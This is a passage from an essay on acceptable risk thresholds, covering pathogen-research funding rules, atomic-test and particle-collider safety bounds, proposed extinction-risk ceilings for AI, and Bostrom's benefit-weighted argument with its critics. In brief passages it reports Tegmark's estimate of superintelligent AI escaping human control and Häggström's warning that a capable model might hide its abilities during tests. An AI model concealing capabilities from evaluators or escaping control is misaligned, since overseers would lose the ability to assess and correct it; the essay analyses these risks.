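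Selgelid treats justice as one of eight considerations, so he doesn't conclude that unfair research should always stop. The others include the importance of the question, the size and manageability of the risks, the quality of the evidence, and whether the public and other countries accept the work. A project can do better or worse on each, and he sets no threshold below which it becomes unacceptable. He also writes that people should be more willing to accept risks that may be unmanageable when they expect the research to be more beneficial. His framework is therefore benefit-weighted with no fixed limit on risk, although a project with very unfairly distributed risks would need stronger support on other grounds.

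He would leave much of the weighing of risk against benefit to the public, and thinks their values and attitudes to risk should guide policy as far as possible. Nobody did much to find out what those values and attitudes were before the ferret experiments. A decision made in the United States or the Netherlands also can't represent the people in other countries who would share the danger.

### The rules of 2016 to 2024

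In May 2016, NSABB recommended that a project satisfy eight principles before receiving federal money. One was that its potential risks were justified by its potential benefits to society, which the 2013 conditions had only implied. Epstein notes that the board didn't require the benefits to be specific, achievable or likely, so a reviewer could in theory accept any amount of risk for "potential" knowledge. The No Blue Sky principle limited this danger by requiring the research to concern a pathogen that could arise naturally.

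The White House adopted similar principles in January 2017, and the health department put them into practice that December, which ended its part of the funding pause. The department's reviewers ranked above NIH, the agency that wanted to fund the projects. NIH couldn't fund a project the reviewers rejected, though it could still decline to fund one they approved.

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024 that covered moderately as well as highly dangerous pathogens and removed exemptions for vaccine development and surveillance. But it also dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Epstein found the omission hard to explain and thought it a serious mistake. Without the principle, researchers could argue that knowledge from a purely speculative pathogen might one day help stop a pandemic, and that this possibility was worth the risk of causing one now. That argument could justify almost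 anything, since nobody can put an upper bound on the value of future knowledge.

### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 ban

On May 5, 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The government published the replacement rules in July 2026. NIH described them in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition of such research.

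The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or a revived extinct one. The policy sets no numerical limit on risk. Like a capability threshold for AI, the ban depends on what the work might produce.

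The government justifies the ban by saying that in some clear cases the benefits don't outweigh the risks, so nobody should do the research "in any circumstance". This looks like a fixed ceiling, but a footnote to the definition of banned research says that some projects will help to develop vaccines and other countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. A researcher can therefore argue that a project is too useful to count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban's strictness will depend on how reviewers use the footnote.

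A single independent body will review any project that might fall under the ban and advise the funding agency. Officials can ask for a faster review when the benefits exceed the risks and the work is critical to national security or needed in a declared emergency. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review process. Their deadlines run from October 2026 to January 2027. The ban does not cover private research unless Congress passes a law.

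Some scientists who wanted stricter oversight were unhappy with the policy. Lipsitch said it could turn out too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If those projects posed little risk of a pandemic, suspending them stopped useful research and added very little safety.

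### What the weighing changed

Epstein reports that the health department reviewed only four proposals under its 2017 rules. Two were among the projects frozen in 2014, and the department approved both after changes meant to increase their benefits and reduce their risks. It funded a third without the part that involved enhanced pathogens, and refused the fourth, submitted in 2024. The weighing did affect decisions, since all four projects were changed or stopped.

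It isn't clear why so few projects were reviewed. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some of them may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. But if that doesn't explain the number, Epstein thinks most of this research wasn't being reviewed.

The people who decided whether a project met the definition often had more influence than those who weighed its benefits. For example, NIH funded a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that altered bat coronaviruses. It decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 rules covered the project, so the department's reviewers never assessed it. NIH has said that this project could not have produced the virus behind COVID-19, whose origin remains disputed. A company that judges whether its own AI model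 has reached a capability threshold has similar power, because a model judged to be below the threshold may never face a closer review.

The funding pauses of 2014 and 2025 stopped far more projects than the reviewers did, and officials imposed both before anyone had weighed the projects individually. The 2026 rules still rely on self-reporting. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might fall under the ban, and their institutions must certify the answer. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the researchers who answer no, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

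## Fixed ceilings for extinction risk: the first atomic test, particle colliders and AI

Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some physicists building the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. One of the project's leaders reportedly said later that he would have accepted a risk of no more than three in a million. He may have been the first to put a number on acceptable extinction risk, although other physicists doubted that the number meant anything.

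### Igniting the atmosphere

Air is mostly nitrogen. A hot enough explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied this danger and wrote up their analysis in 1946. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region produced energy faster than it lost it. They found that the losses would always be greater, because hot electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. Where they lacked data, they assumed the more dangerous possibility. The margin of safety narrowed at very high temperatures, but reaching those would take a far larger bomb than anyone was planning, and even then a further loss of energy would stop the reaction.

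The three physicists gave no probability. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, which made further work "highly desirable". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research, and released it. The parallel is a little loose, since the physicists wrote this warning a year after the test.

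The figure of three in a million comes from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had decided to go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe was below that level. He told her the calculated risk had come out slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". That article gives his limit as one in three million, about nine times stricter.

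Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that he could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Bethe had already argued in print that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". But Kent infers that Compton probably did make the statement, because he never corrected Buck's article.

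If Compton really used this limit, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.3 billion people. He justified the limit by comparing the risk to a Nazi victory, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. A benefit-weighted limit based on that comparison should have become stricter by July 1945, and there is no sign that Compton revised his.

### The bound for Brookhaven's collider

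In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets existed, were stable and had a negative charge, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt each condition.

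Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, wanted to bound the risk with less reliance on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But a strangelet made in such a collision would move so fast that it would probably break apart before doing any harm, whereas one made in a collider might be almost at rest.

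Dar and his colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other nearly head-on in space, which would produce slow strangelets. Over time, these would collect in the gas that forms new stars, and the affected stars would explode. Astronomers would have noticed if this had raised the number of exploding stars by even 50%. From this, they calculated that a gold collision had less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 50 million) over the planned ten years.

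They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this was a mistake, because if the yearly risk were as high as the bound allowed, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed within that time. The bound shows only that an early disaster is unlikely.

Brookhaven's own reviewers made similar mistakes. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they argued that well-established physics "firmly excluded" every disaster. They also used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the risk, and their first version said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such remarks and said they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt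 to seek approval again.

### Kent's ceilings

Kent multiplied the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought the government would obviously refuse to approve RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain, because most people dislike gambling with very large losses. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

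The 120 deaths are an upper limit, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. But he argued that if the bound is the only reassurance, people should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was that high. Theoretical arguments might still justify the experiment, but then physicists have to say how much confidence those arguments deserve.

Kent derived his own ceiling from British rules on nuclear waste. Regulators limited the yearly risk from certain natural events at a disposal site to one in a million. Such an event would typically kill about five people, so the limit corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. For an event that would kill 6 billion people, the same limit on expected deaths means a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion.

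Counting future generations lowers the ceiling further. If Earth supported 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived 100 years, extinction now would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. This is 10 million times the loss Kent first counted, so the ceiling drops to about 10⁻²² a year. He admitted that this step was controversial, partly because it is hard to say who suffers the loss if future people never exist.

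Critics told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of the research. He answered that people who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 people have already taken its benefits into account. He conceded that weighing benefits might make 10⁻¹⁵ too strict, because basic physics could have a small chance, much larger than 10⁻¹⁵, of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. But a laboratory that relies on this argument should say openly that it is taking a risk for the benefits, rather than call the risk negligible.

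Some officials preferred the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent saw little logic in this, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that natural causes kill far more. He wanted governments to agree on a ceiling well before any experiment that posed such a risk, and to consult experts with no stake in the experiment.

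### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced the same fears about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). It commissioned a safety review from five physicists, four of them from its own theory division. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) again relied mainly on cosmic rays. Each of the two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime, while more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least the same energy had already struck the Earth. Cosmic rays had therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on Earth, and about 10³¹ across the visible universe.

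The LHC could in theory produce microscopic black holes slow enough to stay inside the Earth, whereas those made by cosmic rays might pass through it. Ellis and colleagues expected any such black hole to decay almost at once. If electrically charged ones didn't decay, the Earth or the Sun would have stopped some made by cosmic rays long ago, with no visible harm. Uncharged ones might pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and those stars have also survived.

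The reviewers concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". They didn't estimate a probability or say what probability would have been too high, though one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)*.

### When the calculation is the weak point

A number that small is hard to believe, however good the physics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

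P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

Serious mistakes are more common than 1 in 1,000 in many fields. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists may be more careful, but they also make errors when the stakes are high. In the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, the designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed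 a Japanese fisherman.

The argument for RHIC's safety also overlooked the fact that observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. Their new bound, less than 10⁻¹² a year, was lower than the old one. But Dar and colleagues' calculation had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that the result was wrong, far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

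For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They saw no good grounds for assuming it was that low and wanted more work before the collider started.

This seems too pessimistic about the LHC. Most errors in a safety argument would leave the collider just as safe, because a mistake about neutron stars doesn't create a reason to expect black holes that destroy planets. The reviewers also gave several arguments for safety, each of which would matter only if the earlier ones failed, an approach that Ord and colleagues praised. But their general point is hard to dismiss, because even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the estimate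 in their example still rises from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

### Ceilings proposed for AI

The best-known numerical ceiling for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks (2025)*, he reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The article also gives estimates of the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

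If these estimates are right, the gap is larger than that. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, which is a million times Russell's looser ceiling and 10 million times his stricter one.

His starting point is also debatable, because American regulators' working limit for serious reactor core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser than his figure for a meltdown. But he makes the ceiling for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown. If a meltdown eventually killed 1,000 people, a rule that treated every expected death equally would make the ceiling for extinction 8 million times stricter. His range is best read as a rough upper limit on what could be consistent with nuclear safety, and it happens to include the asteroid test's 10⁻⁹.

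Max Tegmark has asked AI companies to estimate the risk before anyone argues about a limit. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight (2025)*, he and three of his students at MIT define the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. The name refers to Compton's calculation. The paper describes that story as apocryphal and gives Compton's limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. Tegmark's own estimate is 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that estimates from several companies, calculated in an agreed way, would create political pressure for safety rules.

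The same paper warns that a single probability isn't enough if the danger recurs. If humans lose control with probability *p* each time they rely on one AI to supervise a stronger one, their chance of still being in control after doing so *n* times is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a much looser limit. Häggström reports that Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction probability a person would accept from AI, and set his own at 2%. Aaronson reasons that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might help prevent them, so his ceiling rests on a personal judgment about AI's benefits. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

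Häggström doesn't give a specific limit of his own, but he says it is far below current risk levels. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he is reluctant to rely on this calculation alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

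### Extending ordinary safety limits to extinction

Regulators already limit individuals' risk of death, and those limits could also apply to extinction. If the probability that everyone dies is *p*, each person's risk of death is at least *p*. A limit of one in a million a year on any individual's risk therefore also caps the yearly risk of extinction at one in a million.

The Dutch formula for accidents with many victims gives a very different answer. It sets the limit for 10 × *N* deaths at 10⁻⁵ / *N*² a year. For 8 billion deaths, *N* is 800 million, and the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. The table compares these limits with the ceilings Russell and Kent proposed.

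| Rule | Highest yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| British upper limit on one person's risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Common stricter limit on one person's risk | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Russell's ceiling | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 80 to 8 |
| Kent, counting people alive today | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 |
| Kent, counting future generations | 10⁻²² | under a trillionth |
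| Dutch formula | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | about a tenth of a trillionth |

The last column counts only people alive today. The limits differ so much mainly because they protect different things. A limit on one person's risk stays the same however many others would die at the same time. Kent started from a British limit of one in a million but held the expected number of deaths constant, which gave a ceiling a billion times stricter.

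Neither approach is clearly right. The limits on risk to individuals were never meant to control disasters on their own. But Kent compares a risk to the whole world with the risk from one waste site, and a country with many hazardous sites accepts more expected deaths in total than it allows from any one of them. Nobody has shown that the Dutch formula makes sense for billions of deaths.

Nobody could verify that an AI system met the Dutch limit. A risk of 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year means one catastrophe in about 6 × 10²² years, while the universe is about 14 billion years old. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, the chance of an error in the safety argument would matter far more than the calculated risk, and it would be difficult to show that this chance was even as low as one in a million. Kent had made a similar point about colliders in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at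 RHIC*, calling a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the danger is a global catastrophe.

### What would the public accept?

A government could also ask people what risk they would take. *The Black Hole Case (2009)* recounts that before the LHC started, John Ellis, one of its safety reviewers, told an audience about a poll in which most people thought the collider wasn't worth the risk. Those people may have wanted a ceiling close to zero, or may not have believed the physicists' assurances.

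Polls about AI can be equally hard to interpret. In a Blue Rose Research survey of about 2,300 people from September 2026, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, notes that Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party and that critics have accused its AI polls of leading questions. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how likely people think the danger is, not how much risk they would accept. Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity might still accept a 1% risk in return for a cure for cancer, while others might refuse a risk of one in a million even though they think the danger is remote. To find a ceiling, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would accept a given probability of extinction over a given period in return for specific benefits,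 then change the probability until their answer changed.

### A ceiling far below current estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he added that the company was "trying its best". His estimate is a personal judgment, but if it is right, it implies a risk of at least 1% a year. A 1% annual risk is 100 times the loosest limit in the table, 10,000 times the one-in-a-million limit, and about 6 × 10²⁰ times the Dutch limit.

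If Hubinger is even roughly right, every rule in the table would forbid companies from continuing as they are, and so would Aaronson's 2%. Governments could therefore act without first settling whether the limit should be one in a million or one in a billion.

People who reject the ceilings therefore often dispute the risk estimate. Franzen, a technology journalist, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AIs to help defend them. This argument may be a reason to put the risk below 10%. It can't justify an estimate below one in a million unless someone is almost completely certain that it is correct, and few arguments about future technology deserve that much confidence.

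For the most powerful systems, then, a ceiling of one in a million or lower would in practice mean stopping development. Russell seems comfortable with this, since he signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban wouldn't have to be permanent. Collider physicists could make a convincing case for safety because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. No such record exists for machines smarter than people, so AI developers would need other evidence, such as a much better understanding of how their models form goals.

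The same ceiling might be workable for weaker models. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their argument would rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They replied that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. A developer could similarly argue that a model lacks some ability that every plausible route to extinction requires, and a regulator could use capability thresholds to check this. However, Häggström points out that testers can't cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might hide its abilities during tests. The developer's argument would therefore get weaker as models became more dangerous.

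Some critics would call any ceiling based on tiny probabilities unworkable, because almost any activity has some remote chance of ending in disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* replies that this objection isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". A more practical problem is that a very low ceiling rewards people for producing very low risk estimates. In Buck's account, the risk came out just under Compton's limit. An AI company facing a limit of one in a billion could multiply together the failure probabilities of safeguards that might all fail at once, as Fouchier did for his flu laboratory. Kent's outside experts would help, and so would Ord and colleagues' suggestion that one team argue for safety while another looks for ways disaster could happen.

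A ceiling also leaves out the dangers that AI might reduce. Those dangers are why Aaronson accepts a 2% risk, and Bostrom has since argued that much higher risks could be worth taking. Even people who want a strict ceiling need some way to judge progress above it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI? (2026)*, that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over 8 million lives on average. By the same calculation, cutting it from 10% to 1% would save about 720 million. A company that achieved this would still be at 10,000 times a limit of one in a million for the decade, and would get no credit under a pass-or-fail rule. If governments adopted a ceiling but didn't enforce it by stopping development, they would also need a rule requiring companies above it to keep reducing the risk.

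## Accepting high extinction risk for very large benefits: Bostrom's argument and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could cure aging, people might live longer on average by building it, even if it had a high chance of killing them all. He points out that everyone alive today is already on course to die, most of them within several decades. A very low limit on extinction risk is easiest to defend if people would be safe without the technology.

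In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during a dangerous operation but will die before long without it. This differs from other writers' earlier comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is in no danger, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

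Bostrom's argument is probably the strongest one for a benefit-weighted limit on AI risk, partly because he measures the benefit and the loss in the same unit, years of life. Gryphon couldn't use a single unit for both in its analysis of pathogen research.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He also leaves out questions he considers "arcane", such as whether AIs have moral status. In replies to critics under the forum version, he wrote that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical view, and thinks it is worth working out what that part implies.

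### The 97% calculation

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. He gets this by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy, roughly 73, and rounding. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that everyone will face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for the rest of their lives. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 more years. If superintelligence goes badly, he assumes that everyone dies at once.

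Let *p* be the probability that it goes badly. Launching superintelligence immediately, rather than never, raises the average number of years people have left when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *p* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the break-even formula *B*/(*B* + *L*), with a benefit of 1,360 extra years and a loss of 40.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But much smaller gains would justify large risks too. He accounts for better lives by multiplying the years after a successful launch by a quality weight. The table shows the break-even probability for several gains, both if life stays as good as it is now and if it becomes twice as good.

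| Extra years of life after success | Break-even, same quality of life | Break-even, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 51% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 71% | 86% |
| 1,360 | 97% | 99% |

Under Bostrom's method, a ceiling of one in a million would match the break-even probability only if success gave each person about 21 extra minutes of life. Someone who accepts the method can therefore doubt most of what Bostrom expects from superintelligence and still reject every ceiling that Russell or Kent proposed.

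The 97% figure is for extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of building a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with people's) could be even higher, because such an AI might not kill everyone.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom's fuller models drop the assumption that every year of life is worth the same. Many people care less about the distant future, so he tries a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. The 40 years people now expect are then worth about 18 present years, and the 1,400 years about 33, so the break-even probability falls from 97% to 44%.

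If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the break-even rises further, to 72%. Bostrom then allows for risk aversion by assuming that each extra year adds less value than the one before. His middle setting, taken from research on how people value length of life, lowers the figure to about 61%.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% |
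| 3% annual discount rate | 44% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% |
| Moderate risk aversion | about 61% |

The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how risk-averse people are. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Without discounting, a person with his middle setting for risk aversion would accept a 40% chance of death for the same doubling, which many people would probably also refuse. Someone who would accept at most a 5% chance of death to double their lifespan would accept up to about 23% for the full 1,400 years, which is still far above any ceiling meant for extinction risk.

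It is also above many experts' estimates of the danger. The typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, according to Fortune (2026). *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 AI researchers in a 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. A person could agree with Evan Hubinger that the risk is above 10% and still conclude from Bostrom's model that launching would be better than never launching.

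Bostrom's later models also allow for delay, which might lower the risk while keeping the benefits. He doesn't recommend a policy based on any of the models, and says that they don't support one on their own.

### When the benefit is a conjecture

The possible loss in Bostrom's calculation is the death of people who already exist, while the possible gain depends on a cure for aging that nobody has found. A superintelligence that left everyone alive might not find one either, or its owners might not share it. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has a 1% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and a 99% chance of changing nothing. People who survived the launch could then expect about 54 years on average, and the break-even probability of extinction would be about 25%. With a 0.1% chance of success, the break-even probability would be about 3%.

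Doubt about the benefit tightens the limit, but a larger promised benefit can offset it. If the 0.1% chance were of living 1.4 million years, the break-even risk would again be 97%. Under a plain expected-value rule, someone can justify a risk of extinction, however high, by describing a good enough future, as long as the chance of reaching it doesn't shrink as fast as the promised benefit grows. This is a serious weakness when the forecasts come from companies that want to build the technology.

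Bostrom could reply that discounting limits the risk a longer life can justify, but that there is no similar limit on how good life might become. At a discount rate of 3% a year, even an endless life is worth only about 33 present years, so extra years alone can't raise the break-even risk above about 45%. If life were ten times better, the break-even risk would be 94%, and if it were a hundred times better, over 99%.

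A stricter solution is to cap the value of any future. Bostrom discusses one version, which he calls the "full cup" stance, under which living much beyond 70 adds little to a person's life. Curing aging would then be worth much less. He rejects this stance because people may be judging old age by the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He also cites a study which found that more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

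A maximum on how much a future can be worth also has to be very low to make much difference. If no future could be worth more than ten times the life a person already expects, the rule would still allow a 90% risk. The limit on risk would fall to 0.1% only if the best possible future were about 0.1% better than that life. Anybody who wants a low limit therefore has to reject Bostrom's way of weighing risks against benefits, or count a loss that he leaves out.

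Superintelligence may also not be the only way to live longer. One commenter on the forum asked why Bostrom's main calculations did not include the chance that other medical research would slow aging within a few decades. If such research could raise the average remaining lifespan to 200 years, the discounted break-even would fall from 44% to about 12%. Bostrom agreed that progress of this kind would be a reason for more caution about AI, but said it had been slow so far.

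Some outcomes could also be worse than death. Another commenter feared an AI that obeys a few powerful people and lets them dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's simple model has no such outcome, and including one would lower the break-even risk.

### Future generations

The calculation's largest omission is the loss of future people's lives. Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, at 100 years each, comes to over a billion years for every person alive today. Adding those years to the loss while leaving the benefit unchanged reduces the break-even probability from 97% to about one in a million. The choice of whom to count therefore matters far more than discounting or risk aversion.

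Bostrom himself made future generations central to several of his earlier papers. A supporter of his method could reply that superintelligence might also protect those generations. If humanity otherwise had a 10% chance of extinction, and a successful launch would remove that risk, the break-even risk would rise again to about 10%. Counting future people makes the result depend mostly on whether AI would prevent more extinction risk than it causes, and nobody has good estimates of either.

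Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the analysis was nearly useless because it left out future people. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom's numbers support this worry, since they justify a 20% risk of extinction for a 1% chance of 1,400 years of life. If ten generations in a row each took such a risk, humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving all ten.

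Habryka also imagined asking politicians about a world in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident that practically all of them would call it a catastrophe, even though no one's life would be shortened. Bostrom answered that governments don't follow any single moral view, but their behavior is closer to benefiting current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Another commenter cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

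But people alive today can want humanity to continue without valuing future generations equally. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves these wishes out. Even a person-affecting view could include them, since the people who hold them are now alive. Bostrom replied that people also care about their aging parents, which favors speed, and he suspects this roughly cancels out the caution favored by concern for children. He left the wish that humanity survive for a separate analysis.

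### One choice for everyone

Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence launch the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused frontier developers of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Even people who accepted the same forecasts would disagree about whether the gamble was worth taking. With a 3% discount rate and no change in quality of life, a person with 60 years left breaks even at a risk of about 34%, and a person with 8 years left at about 80%. A 50% risk would therefore be worth taking for the second person but not for the first. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He thinks people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

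This conflict can be extreme even when the average outcome improves. Bostrom notes that *p* could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average would be 56 years per person, more than the present 40, so the launch would be an improvement under the simple model, though most people would call it mass murder. Bostrom's fuller models reduce the value of very long lives, which weakens this result, but they still compare totals and ignore whether anyone agreed to be sacrificed.

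Kulveit objected that in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a planner decides for the patient. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the risks can inform a decision without settling who should make it. He also expected the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and wanted to know how people should try to influence them.

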